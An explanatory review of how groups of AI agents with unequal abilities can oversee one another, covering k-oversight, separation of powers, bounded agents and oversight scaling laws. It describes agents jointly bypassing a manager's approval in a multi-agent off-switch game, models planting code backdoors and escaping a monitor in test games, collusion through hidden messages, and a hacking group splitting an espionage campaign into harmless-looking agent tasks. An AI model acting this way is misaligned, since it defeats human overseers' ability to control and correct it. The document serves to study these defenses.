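# Oversight of groups of AI agents with unequal capabilities

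## What it means for AI agents to check one another without one in charge

Oversight of a group of AI agents means observing what the agents do, judging whether it is acceptable, and being able to correct or stop them when it is not. People can do this themselves or hand some of it to the agents. An agent here is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, with tools, memory and some freedom to decide how. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which a language model plans the next step, the software around it turns the plan into an action such as running a command or editing a file, and the model uses the outcome to plan again. A system without this loop is only a chatbot or a fixed script. Several agents make up a multi-agent system once they can affect what the others do or know, whether by exchanging messages or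 just by editing the same files.

Few organisations have deliberately built such systems. Reid and colleagues talked to companies in mid-2026 and found that agents working for different employees mostly encounter each other by accident, in shared documents, calendars and codebases. Programming is the exception, because commercial coding tools already start several worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. The way work is divided creates pressure to connect agents deliberately. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that processes new hires and needs another to open their accounts and a third to set up payroll. For now, most groups serve a single principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences,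 Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, dated 11 June 2026, describes groups with several principals as only beginning to emerge.

People cannot read everything these groups produce, because actions and messages multiply with the number of agents. A failure can also spread through the system before anyone opens the log. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), AI systems make errors at rates and in patterns that a review of outputs does not detect, and testing beforehand cannot cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. Somebody therefore has to check while the agents are running. But *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, has called meaningful real-time human oversight of long-running autonomous processes a practical impossibility. A stop button cannot undo an irreversible action, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that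 supervision close enough to prevent such actions can cancel the benefit of autonomy. These arguments rest mostly on speed and volume. The size of the shortfall is hard to estimate because, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes, no validated measures of how well people oversee multi-agent systems have been published.

Because people cannot keep up with the agents' work, one idea is to use agents to check agents. The obvious way to do this is to put the best available model in charge of the rest. However, nobody has verified that overseer AIs share the aims of the people relying on them, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names as a core research gap. If a single chief overseer goes wrong, the only ones left above it are the people who already could not keep up. The alternative is peer oversight, in which agents of the same rank check one another's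 work.

### Observing, judging and correcting

Suppose four coding agents maintain a payroll program in one repository, a shared store of code that keeps every past version. One agent is much more capable than the others and is rewriting the module that calculates tax, while the three weaker agents fix small bugs and write tests.

All four can observe the changes, because the repository records them. Depending on logging and permissions, they may not see the commands the strong agent ran on its own machine, the pages it consulted, or the drafts it threw away. A weak agent with full access can observe more than a strong agent without it, at least until there is more to observe than the weak agent can process.

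Judging is harder to share. The weaker agents can run the tests, and they can probably tell whether a ten-line bug fix matches its description. With three thousand lines of new tax code, they can confirm little more than that the tests pass. If the code mishandles an unusual case that no test covers, they may be unable to notice. The strong agent can easily judge all of their work.

Correcting, in this setting, means refusing to merge a change, undoing one already made, or revoking another agent's access. The repository's settings determine who may do these things, and they can require two approvals for every change or give each agent the right to undo any other's work. Undoing a change takes hardly any skill. (Knowing when to do it takes judgement, and so does repairing a program that other code has since come to depend on.)

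People can distribute observation and correction fairly evenly among agents by granting permissions. Most of the trouble with unequal groups starts because people cannot grant the ability to judge in the same way.

### Who holds the power to correct

In a hierarchical design, one agent can direct or overrule the others, but not the reverse. In a non-hierarchical design, no agent has standing authority over all the others, although people may still have it. The repository would be hierarchical if the strong agent could reject anybody's changes and nobody could reject its own.

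*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) shows how small the difference can be between a team with one agent in charge and a team without. Its teams had five roles (Researcher, Analyst, Writer, Critic and Manager) and wrote business reports about laptops. In the hierarchical version, the Manager could reject a piece of work and require its author to revise it, at most twice per report. In the flat version, the Manager could only comment, and its instructions said it had no authority to make anyone redo a task. A worker faced no penalty for ignoring a rejection, so the Manager's authority consisted of wording in a prompt and software that sent the work back. The paper describes the two versions as differing in a single link, which is nearly right, but the hierarchical Manager also reviewed the team's whole shared record after each step, while the flat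 one reviewed only the latest output. The versions therefore differed in what the Manager observed as well as in its power to require corrections. A panel of AI judges scored the flat teams' reports somewhat higher, though most of the content had no answer key.

In that flat team, no member could force a correction. A non-hierarchical design can still allow forced corrections if it puts that power somewhere other than in one agent. Researchers worked out many of the options long before language models. Horling and Lesser (2005), in *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms*, define an organisation of agents by its roles, relationships and authority structures, and catalogue the main types. In a hierarchy, as they describe it, information travels up a tree and control travels down. This structure handles large groups well, but the agent at the top can become a bottleneck, and its failure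 can bring down the whole system.

A peer network has no hierarchy, and its agents interact as their roles require, without an overarching plan. In the repository, whichever agents depend on a piece of code would review it. In a voting body, the group holds the power to correct and decides by vote whether a change goes in or comes out.

In a market, agents bid for tasks or resources. They accept the auctioneer's decision about who won but do not give the auctioneer authority over how they operate. An agent that works badly can lose business. Horling and Lesser list collusion among bidders as a weakness of markets.

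Federations are closer to hierarchies. Each group of agents gives up some autonomy to a delegate, which represents the group in dealings with other groups' delegates. A delegate has considerable power within its own group but none over the other delegates, so a federation of several groups still has no overall leader. Reid and colleagues use the term "federated governance" differently, to describe several organisations that run their own agents under common rules.

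In polycentric governance, several independent centres make and enforce rules. Reid and colleagues expect it on the open internet, where no central authority exists and any order depends on participants voluntarily adopting common standards. Horling and Lesser's agent "societies" are similar. They are open systems in which agents come and go under shared norms, and an agent that breaks those norms may lose reputation or face a penalty.

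*A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that the clear lines of authority in a hierarchy reduce the indecision and oscillation that can affect fully egalitarian teams. Horling and Lesser conclude that no single form of organisation suits every situation.

### Authority without ability, and the reverse

All of these designs settle who may decide. None of them settles who can tell what the right decision is.

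Suppose the repository requires three of the four agents to approve every change. The strong agent submits its tax module with a clear description. The weaker agents run the tests, find that the description matches what little of the code they can follow, and approve. After a hundred such changes, the strong agent has designed most of the program, though it never had more than one vote in four. No agent is formally in charge, but the strong agent makes most of the decisions because the others cannot follow most of its work.

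The opposite problem can also occur. If one of the weaker agents has a veto over the tax module, it has authority it cannot use well. It can approve every change or block changes more or less at random.

Horling and Lesser argued twenty years ago, in discussing hierarchies, that sending an agent more information is wasted effort unless it has the computing power and methods to use it. They describe designs that place each decision with an agent that has both the relevant information and the authority to act. When there is a large capability gap between two agents, meaning that one is much better at the task at hand, the only such agent may be the one whose work needs checking.

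Studies of authority can easily miss differences in ability. Agachan and colleagues define asymmetric influence as one agent's power to reject another's work and force a revision, which covers authority but not ability. They also filled the roles at random from a pool of five frontier models and kept the same assignment for both versions of each report. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of authority, but it limits their evidence to groups of roughly comparable agents. It cannot show what happens when a Writer is far more capable than its Manager.

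### Measuring the gap

Which agent is stronger depends on the task. An agent that writes excellent code may be poor at judging a contract. Reid and colleagues call the capabilities of current agents jagged, meaning that they are very high in some domains, lower in others, and not always reliable even where they are high.

Researchers often express the gap between two agents in Elo points, a scale that comes from chess. It turns the difference between two ratings into a probability of winning. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, apply it to contests between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and an opponent that tries to get past it, the Houdini. If their ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

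P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the Guard's chance of winning is one half. If the Houdini leads by 400 points, the exponent is 1 and the Guard's chance is 1/(1 + 10), or one in eleven. The Guard's chance is about 24% when the Houdini leads by 200 points and about 1% when it leads by 800. The 400 in the formula is only a convention from chess. The ratings compare players within one pool and do not measure absolute ability.

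Engels and colleagues gave every model two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, since skill at catching a deception need not match skill at carrying one out. They then asked how these task ratings depend on general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers. Their formula has three pieces. Below some level of general ability g₁, a model cannot really play and its task rating stays flat at a minimum, E_min. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, the rating climbs in a straight line:

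E_task = E_min + α(g − g₁)

Above g₂ the rating is flat again, because further ability no longer helps. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, however clever they are otherwise.

The slope α determines how much a gap in general ability matters on a given task. Suppose Guards and Houdinis start from the same minimum and both gain half a point of task rating for every point of general ability. A 400-point gap in general ability then becomes a 200-point gap in task rating, and the weaker side wins about 24% of the time instead of 9%. In the real games, the slopes and starting levels differed between the two roles and between games, so a general rating alone is a poor guide to whether a particular overseer can catch a particular agent.

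Most of these games set one overseer against an opponent or had one judge listen to two debaters. The closest to a group was the party game Mafia, in which five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy. Engels and colleagues list villagers of differing ability among the variations they did not try, so they did not test a group of unequal agents checking one of its own members.

### Why the best checkers are the hardest to trust

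A checker can judge the strong agent's hardest work only if it is about as strong on that task. In the repository, the natural reviewer for the tax module is a second strong agent, and the easiest way to get one is to start another copy of the same model. But Reid and colleagues point out that all copies share the same flaws. In an earlier report, from 2025, they warned that agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs, and that agents in a group can reinforce each other's errors until they reach a false consensus. If two copies both approve the tax module, the second approval may add very little. Errors that several agents tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and they weaken every scheme that counts agreement as evidence.

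A weaker checker may be easier to trust because developers may have studied it for longer and it may be less capable of elaborate deception. The Singapore Consensus lists a version of this as a research frontier, in which people and relatively trusted, weaker systems together monitor smarter, untrusted ones. However, a weaker checker may not understand what it is checking.

This choice is less painful when work is much easier to check than to produce. Coding is one such case, because a program can run the tests and errors show up quickly. Reid and colleagues contrast it with law, where checking takes a qualified practitioner, and with long-range planning, where no answer exists to compare a plan against. An arrangement that works for coding may well fail in those fields.

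Some designs try to rely less on judgement. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) divides control among the agents so that at least k of them are responsible for any harmful outcome, meaning that each could have prevented it. The paper calls this property k-oversight. When k is two, a rogue agent cannot cause the harm alone.

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the full research agenda behind the June 2026 funding call, gives a fair idea of what the field regards as unsolved. It names the lack of realistic, reproducible test environments as the first bottleneck, since without them nobody can properly compare oversight methods. The part on oversight, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, asks for ways to detect when agents collude, including through hidden messages, against the interests of those who rely on their independence.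 It also asks for tools that trace a failure to the agent, interaction or chain of delegation that caused it, and for tests of whether safety protocols hold up when a whole group of agents tries to subvert them. Its last item includes agents that keep a population cooperative and stable where central mechanisms are "undesirable or infeasible".

The agenda covers unequal ability under other headings, once as a variable that models of agent populations should include and again under "scalable oversight", the established name for research on how weaker overseers can supervise stronger systems. That research has mostly involved one overseer and one system at a time, and the agenda calls for extending it to groups.

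## Dividing control so that no agent can cause harm alone

Banks often have one employee enter a large payment and another release it, so that neither can steal the money alone. Information security specialists call this separation of duty. Dividing control among AI agents in this way makes oversight rely less on judgement, because a dangerous agent needs help from at least one other to cause harm, even if nobody has understood what it is doing.

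*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, by Sarah Mohsen and Pavel Naumov, formalizes this idea as a property called k-oversight. The agents in its model differ only in which decisions they control. The model leaves out skill, which matters a great deal when agents have unequal capabilities.

### Decisions as a graph

The model is a graph. Each decision node is a situation in which someone must make a decision, and it belongs to at most one agent. Arrows lead from it to the situations that can follow. Nodes without outgoing arrows are the possible endings, some of which are harmful.

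An agent's strategy is a choice of one arrow at every node it controls. A strategy avoids harm from a given node if following it from there prevents every harmful ending, whatever the other agents do. An agent is responsible for a harmful ending if it had such a strategy at any node on the path to that ending. Mohsen and Naumov call this counterfactual responsibility because it depends on what the agent could have done instead. A mechanism has k-oversight if every path from a starting node to a harmful ending has at least k responsible agents.

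Mohsen and Naumov's introductory example has three factories and three lakes. Factory F1 can dump its waste in lake A or B, F2 in B or C, and F3 in A or C, and they dump in that order. Two loads in one lake kill its fish. Suppose a separate agent runs each factory. If F1 picks A and F2 picks B, F3 can still save all the fish by picking C, so F3's agent is responsible if it picks A instead. But if F1 picks A and F2 picks C, fish will die wherever F3 dumps. F2's agent could have picked B, but that would not have guaranteed that the fish survived, because F3 might then have picked A. So nobody is responsible, which Mohsen and Naumov call a responsibility gap. The gap closes if one agent runs both F2 and F3, since that agent can always send its two loads to the two lakes that F1 left alone.

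Splitting control more finely therefore doesn't always add oversight, because it can leave every agent with too little power to prevent harm. Approval rules can have the same problem. Suppose three of the four agents in the payroll repository must approve a change. If one of the weaker agents refuses, the author and the other two can still pass it. When everybody approves a harmful change, only the author could have prevented it alone, by not submitting it. If all four must approve, each agent has a veto and the repository has four-oversight.

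### The six factories

The main example keeps the three lakes but has six factories. F4, F5 and F6 have the same choices as F1, F2 and F3, so four factories border each lake. Killing the fish in a lake now takes four loads. The factories dump in order from F1 to F6.

One agent could run all six and avoid harm by spreading the loads evenly. This arrangement is only one-oversight, because nobody else can step in if the agent fails. So the company uses three agents. Red runs F1 and F4, Amber runs F2 and F5, and Green runs F3 and F6.

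If each lake holds one load after the first three dumps, the fish are safe, because only two of the remaining factories border each lake and no lake can end up with more than three loads. Otherwise, one lake holds two loads, another holds one and the last holds none. The lakes with one or none can still end up with at most three loads, so their fish are safe. The fish in the lake with two loads die only if both remaining factories on its shore dump there. Those factories belong to different agents, and either agent could send its waste elsewhere. Two agents are therefore responsible for any harm that occurs, and the arrangement has two-oversight.

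Two agents can achieve the same result if Pink runs F1, F2 and F3 and Purple runs F4, F5 and F6. Either agent can guarantee safety from the start by putting its three loads in three different lakes, because the other agent can add at most two loads to any of those lakes.

Against k rogue agents that collude, the group needs (k+1)-oversight.

### Why k agents are enough

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of the decisions gives k-oversight, then some division among exactly k agents does too. The proof attaches a rank to every node. Harmful endings have rank 0 and safe endings have infinite rank. The ranks of all other nodes must satisfy two conditions:

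- rank(u) ≤ rank(v) + 1 for every arrow from u to v, so no move lowers the rank by more than one;
- rank(u) ≤ rank(v) for at least one arrow out of u, so whoever decides at u can always avoid lowering it.

Suppose every starting node has rank k or higher, and each agent i from 1 to k controls all the nodes of rank i. A path that ends in harm must come down to rank 0 without skipping a rank, so at some point each agent i moves from rank i to rank i − 1. Each agent could instead have taken an arrow that kept the rank from falling. Each could therefore have prevented the harm alone, and could have planned to do so from the start.

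The proof also has to show that such ranks exist whenever k-oversight does. It ranks each node by the smallest number of agents responsible on any path from there to harm. A move can remove only the moving agent's power to prevent harm, so this number falls by at most one with each move.

The algorithm finds the highest possible ranks by working backwards from the harmful endings.

1. Collect the harmful endings, then keep adding every node from which all arrows lead into the collection. Harm is unavoidable from these nodes, and they have rank 0.
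2. Add every node with at least one arrow into the collection, and again every node from which all arrows lead into it. The new nodes have rank 1.
3. Repeat for rank 2, rank 3 and so on until nothing new joins. Whatever is still outside has infinite rank.

Control can be divided to achieve k-oversight if and only if every starting node has rank at least k. When this condition holds, the ranks also show which agent should control which node.

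Mohsen and Naumov stop at two-oversight for the six factories, but working backwards with their algorithm gives the starting node rank 3, so three-oversight is possible. One way to get it is to let Pink run the first three factories and give F4, F5 and F6 to three other agents. Pink could then have prevented harm by spreading its loads evenly, and each of the two agents still able to dump in the endangered lake could have prevented it by refusing. This uses four agents, one more than the theorem requires. If there are only three, control of F5 has to depend on the situation. One agent runs it when lake B is in danger and another when lake C is. The construction assigns situations to agents, so control of a machine may pass from one agent to another as the situation changes.

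The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the graph, but the graph can be enormous. Six two-way choices produce 64 endings, and a coding agent has far more than two options at every step. Somebody also has to identify the harmful endings in advance. The method probably suits short, fixed procedures, such as releasing a payment, much better than open-ended work.

### An agent too weak to find the move

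An agent counts as responsible if a preventing strategy exists. Whether the agent could ever find the strategy makes no difference.

In the Pink and Purple example, suppose Pink is too weak to plan and picks a lake at random for each of its three factories. Only two of the eight equally likely results put one load in each lake. In the other six, some lake holds two loads, and Purple runs both of the remaining factories on its shore. A rogue Purple can then kill the fish without further help, so it succeeds 75% of the time even though the mechanism still meets the definition of two-oversight.

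If Pink is instead the rogue and Purple the weak agent, Pink puts two loads in lake A. The fish die only if Purple happens to choose A for both F4 and F6, which has a probability of ½ × ½, or 25%. The weak agent does less damage when it moves last, because the rogue cannot wait for its mistakes and exploit them.

The three-agent arrangement has a different weakness. If Red is rogue and Green chooses at random, they have the same 25% chance of filling lake A. Amber can't prevent this, even if it is the most capable of the three, because neither of its factories borders that lake.

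A higher k can make up for some weak agents. Suppose k agents are responsible for every possible harm, r of them are rogue and another w cannot find the move that would prevent it. As long as r + w is smaller than k, at least one agent can and will prevent the harm. A weak agent reduces oversight by one, just as a rogue agent does, so a group with three-oversight can tolerate one of each. But if one agent is far more capable than the rest, and only that agent can recognise a dangerous change, then w includes every other agent and safety depends on the strong one however large k is.

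Random choice is a crude way to represent a weak agent, and the factory problem is easy. In the repository, preventing harm might require finding an error in three thousand lines of tax code. An agent with a veto can prevent harm without any skill by refusing everything. This counts as perfect prevention in the model, which has no penalty for work that never gets done. In practice, a weak reviewer has to choose between letting some harm through and blocking a lot of good work.

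### Counting faulty members

Computer scientists have long studied a related problem, in which the members of a group must agree on something even though some of them are faulty and may tell different things to different members. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that, with unsigned messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones. It takes four members to tolerate one faulty member and seven to tolerate two.

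Three members are too few if one of them may lie. Suppose agent A has to announce whether a change should go in, and it tells B yes and C no. When C reports to B that A said no, B cannot tell whether A gave two different answers or C is misreporting A's answer. With a fourth member, each can compare more reports and go by the majority. Signatures also help, because B can then see A's conflicting answers for itself. The one-third limit no longer applies if nobody can forge a signature and messages arrive on time.

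k-oversight needs only f + 1 responsible agents to guard against f rogue ones. It needs so few because everyone in the model sees the same situation and a single refusal is enough, so the agents never have to agree.

Neither threshold depends on the members' ability. In the agreement problem, a member is faulty if it departs from the protocol, which only requires it to pass on messages and follow the majority. Three weak agents that honestly misjudge the tax module still follow the protocol, so the group agrees to merge a bad change even though no member is faulty. If misjudgements counted as faults, the guarantee would not hold for any change that a third or more of the members misjudge. Adding more weak members does not help, because the number of faults grows with the group.

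### Separation of powers in AgentCity

Another way to divide control is by function, as constitutions do. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes this for agents that belong to different owners and work together on the open internet, where no single owner can impose rules on the others. In this scheme, agents legislate, software executes and people adjudicate.

The agents legislate by proposing how to break a job into tasks, debating the proposals and voting. A proposal needs at least five sponsors, and 60% of the agents must take part in the vote. Each agent ranks all the options and has one vote, whatever its reputation. The winning proposal becomes a smart contract, a program on a public blockchain that anyone can read and that runs as written. Before the contract takes effect, an automatic check rejects it if it exceeds the budget or breaks another constitutional limit.

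Agents then bid for the tasks, and the contract limits what the winners can do. Agents still do the work, so "software executes" is a simplification. Before anyone evaluates a result, the agent must submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its log, so that it cannot rewrite the log later.

A panel of at least five people adjudicates. It can freeze agents, order sanctions and amend the constitution, but it cannot pass task rules or carry out tasks. Every agent has a registered human owner, who pays for its misconduct. The agents decide what work gets done, while people set the rules for evaluating it.

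The design relies on people reading the contracts that agents produce, because they cannot read the agents' reasoning. This only helps if the readers can tell a good contract from a bad one. Even with equal votes, a strong agent can write most of the rules if the other voters cannot follow its proposals, which is how the strong agent came to dominate the repository. The limits on bidding are also loose. With 15 or more producers, they cap any one agent at roughly 63% of the tasks, so one agent could still do most of them.

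Nobody knows yet whether the scheme works. Ruan and Zhang planned 40 runs with 200 agents each and registered 23 hypotheses in advance, but they report no results. They have completed only pilots with five agents and mock contracts, which confirmed that the experiment was feasible. The planned agents differ in ability only through numbers that the simulation draws for each agent's skill at ten kinds of task. Because the same frontier model will do the reasoning for all of them, the runs cannot test whether weak voters can judge a rule that a stronger model wrote, though they may show whether agents specialise in what they do well.

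Some planned runs will also go past the fault-tolerance limit. In the smallest population, a scripted attack brings the number of hostile agents to about 23 out of 65, or 35%. Ruan and Zhang state that their guarantees do not hold at that level.

The four "clerk" agents, which run the procedures, could also accumulate authority. They have no votes, but one supplies the performance data that voters see, and another turns decisions into code. Ruan and Zhang treat the clerks as trusted and leave corrupted clerks to future work. They also concede that the scheme has no defence left if the human panel fails and most agents are hostile. An earlier paper on the same three-way division, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), begins with agents inside a single enterprise and includes a case study on settling cross-border securities trades.

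It is also unclear whether agents should write the rules at all. Ruan and Zhang cite research by the economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that people comply better with rules they made themselves than with identical rules imposed from outside. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Phan Xuan used 180 simulation runs to compare rules that agents had deliberated on with rules evolved by an external optimisation process. The evolved rules did significantly better where agents had to act collectively, and neither kind improved two-party trading. The two findings could both be true, since Ostrom's is about compliance and this one is about results, but the simulations give little reason to expect agents to write good rules.

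### Limiting what agents are able to do

AgentCity restricts what agents are allowed to do. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, proposes also limiting their abilities. In a bounded multi-agent system, designers limit each agent's knowledge, memory, computing budget, tools or skills, and obtain broad competence by combining the agents. The limits are meant to keep any one agent from having enough capability, information and power to dictate to the rest. Most research on capability gaps tries to help a weak overseer keep up with a strong agent, whereas this proposal would narrow the gap by making the strong agent weaker.

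Which limits work depends on how an agent is built. Hyland and colleagues compare two chess programs, one that looks up positions in a stored table and one that calculates ahead. Extra computing time at each move improves only the program that calculates, so a cap on that time would not restrain the one that uses a table. Designers would have to limit what that program can store.

No agent should have permission to access private data, read untrusted web pages and communicate with the outside all at once, because an attacker could plant instructions on a web page that make the agent send the data out. More generally, Hyland and colleagues would separate knowledge from authority, planning from execution, and proposal from approval.

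They acknowledge several difficulties. Useful and dangerous abilities often overlap, and some work, such as open-ended research, does not divide cleanly. The agent that hands out tasks may need so much information and authority that it becomes the new centre of power, so they suggest giving it a narrow mandate or using several coordinators that check one another. Designers also lack the tools to give an agent a chosen set of abilities. Existing methods for shrinking models mostly aim to preserve ability while saving resources, which is nearly the opposite of what bounding requires. The case for the proposal rests on argument and on analogies with firms, markets and organisms, and how much it would reduce performance is unknown.

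Limits on output may be more practical than limits on skill. In the repository, a cap of two hundred lines per change would keep each change small enough for the weaker reviewers to check. But harmful work can be split into pieces that each look harmless. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had Anthropic's model Claude divide an espionage campaign into benign-looking tasks. Other Claude agents then carried out the tasks. Each agent could have refused its task, but the task itself gave no reason to refuse.

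The two approaches conflict because k-oversight requires every agent to know which situation it is in, while bounding often works by taking that knowledge away. Without it, an agent cannot tell when to use its power to prevent harm.

### Agents that defer alone but not together

All of these designs assume that agents will use their power to prevent harm, or at least let people use theirs. An agent is corrigible if it allows people to oversee it, change it and switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that a group can fail to be corrigible even when every member is corrigible on its own.

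They start from a game with one agent, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The agent could take some action, but it does not know the action's value u to the person in charge. It can act, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the person decide. The person knows u but makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

P(approve) = e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a larger β means a more erratic person. The agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as either alternative. If its belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then it is corrigible exactly when

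|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

An agent that is unsure about an action waits for the person because the person's knowledge is useful, but one that is confident enough goes ahead because the person might refuse by mistake.

The game has no variable for ability, but a wider capability gap could plausibly change both σ and β in ways that give the agent less reason to wait. A more capable agent may be surer of its estimates, which would lower σ. With β at 1, halving σ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the limit on |μ| from 0.5 to 0.125. An overseer that understands less of the work makes more mistakes, which raises β and lowers the limit further.

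With several agents, Agrawal and colleagues look at Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no agent gains by changing only its own. A group is corrigible if "everyone waits" is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, each agent finds waiting at least as good as its alternatives. (They consider only equilibria without randomised choices.)

Their example is a firm with two advertising campaigns, each controlled by a different agent, and one manager who oversees both. If both campaigns run, they share the budget 40/60 and their joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent believes that its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other campaign −0.48, with σ and β both equal to 1. Each agent is individually corrigible because 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5. If the other agent is switched off, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching.

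If both agents are on and waiting, Agent 1 expects 0.39 from continuing to wait and 0.41 from launching without approval, so it launches. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Agent 1 has no reason to go back, because it now expects −0.10 from launching and −0.18 from waiting. The only equilibrium is for both agents to bypass the manager. By launching, each agent prevents the manager from running only the other campaign, which the agent believes is harmful.

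If the values of two agents' actions simply add up, each agent's action adds the same amount to all of the other's options, so it doesn't change how those options compare. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a group of any size is corrigible exactly when all its members are.

When values are not additive, the single-agent test applies to what an agent's action adds once the other agent has acted. For agent 1, this is (0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂, or 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Its variance is 0.32, which gives a limit of 0.16. Its mean is 0.384, well above that limit, so agent 1 fails the test. Small departures from additivity can make an agent fail. If acting together brings a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent with a mean of 0.4 effectively has a mean of 0.55, above the limit of 0.5.

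In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave an example of failure caused by the agents' expectations of each other. Two nations' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. Each nation gets 6 if both systems wait for approval and 3 if both act at once. If only one system acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting is an equilibrium, but so is both acting, because a system that expects the other to act does better by acting too.

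These results are calculations about two agents that choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and have fixed beliefs. They do not include tests on language models. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) earlier studied two agents that can always ask a person for supervision. It worked out what a defending agent must believe about the game and the person's rationality to remain corrigible against an adversary.

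The advertising example also assumes that the agents can override the manager's switch. Permissions that make approval compulsory would remove the problem as long as the agents could not get around them. Otherwise, Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing the system so that the combined value of the agents' actions is close to the sum of their separate values. For the two campaigns, this could mean giving each its own fixed budget, so that launching one takes no money from the other.

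## How well weaker agents judge stronger ones

A veto prevents harm only if its holder recognises the harm in time. Most of the evidence on whether a weaker agent can do this comes from contests with a single overseer or judge, so predictions of how a mixed group would perform are extrapolations.

### Four games

Engels and colleagues based their Guard and Houdini ratings on four games that 14 models played in early 2025. The weakest model was Llama 3.2 3B, and the strongest was the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT.

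In Mafia, the Guards are the villagers, who discuss each day whom to vote out. In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a Guard picks the winner. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini must plant a fault in a working program without the ordinary tests catching it, and the Guard then inspects the code. In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates five simulated months and then decides whether the AI escaped.

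More general ability made models better Guards in all four games, though only slightly in Backdoor Code. Its effect on Houdinis varied much more. They improved more slowly than Guards in Mafia and hardly at all in Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code they improved steeply, which is worrying for anyone who wants weak agents to review a strong agent's code.

If an opponent's extra general ability doesn't make it any better at the task, as was roughly true in Debate and Wargames, the overseer's chance of success depends only on its own rating, so a stronger opponent is no harder to oversee.

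The Backdoor Code result is also less bad than it looks, because strong Houdinis were no better at getting a working backdoor past the Guard. They won more often because they produced working backdoors more often, and even the strongest barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. However, each program was a solution to a programming-contest problem, and Engels and colleagues note that the faults were often obvious to people. A reviewer could miss far more in three thousand lines of tax code spread over several files.

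### Chains of overseers

An overseer that cannot manage a 400-point gap might still manage one of 200. In nested oversight, a trusted weak model checks a somewhat stronger one, which becomes trusted if it passes and then checks a model that is stronger still. The chain works only if every check succeeds, so for n checks

P(chain succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability are evenly matched, and each point of general ability adds a point on the task. A single check across a 400-point gap then succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two 200-point checks lowers the chance of success to 6%, because each check succeeds only 24% of the time and both must succeed.

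Now suppose the task favours overseers, so that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. One check across the whole gap succeeds 50% of the time. A chain of two succeeds 58% of the time, a chain of three 56%, and a chain of four 52%. Adding a check makes each one easier but also adds another chance to fail, and beyond two checks the added risk outweighs the benefit.

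Engels and colleagues estimate that, with a gap of 400 points and the best number of checks for each game, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. They calculated these figures from fitted lines, without running any chains of checks. Their 14 models differed by at most 274 points, so a 400-point gap also lies outside their data. Much of Debate's lead comes from the scoring, because a judge guessing at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. In Wargames, stronger Houdinis did barely better than weaker ones, so the 9.4% is probably due to weak monitors playing badly at any gap.

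Multiplying the probabilities treats the checks as independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real checks may depend on each other, so errors could compound or partly cancel. I expect compounding to be more common, since a misaligned model that goes undetected may deliberately approve another misaligned model.

The risk also recurs with each new generation of models. If each use of the chain has a 10% chance of failing, at least one failure is more likely than not by the seventh use.

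Nested oversight is a chain of authority, not a peer design. In the payroll repository, a person might vouch for the weakest agent, which vouches for the next, and so on up to the strong one. Each agent has authority over a more capable agent, which has no authority over it. If the weakest agent wrongly clears the second, nobody else reviews the second, which then clears the third. In a peer design, several agents would review each one, but the calculations do not cover that case.

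Nobody seems to have rerun the four games with newer models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026) still relies on earlier work for its statement that oversight success falls as the capability gap grows.

### Why a second strong agent helps

Debate is more promising than its 51.7% suggests, because each debater uses its abilities against the other. Suppose the strong agent in the repository submits its tax module, and a second strong agent objects that the code overtaxes employees who join mid-year. A weak agent that could never have found this error itself can check who is right by running the program on one such employee.

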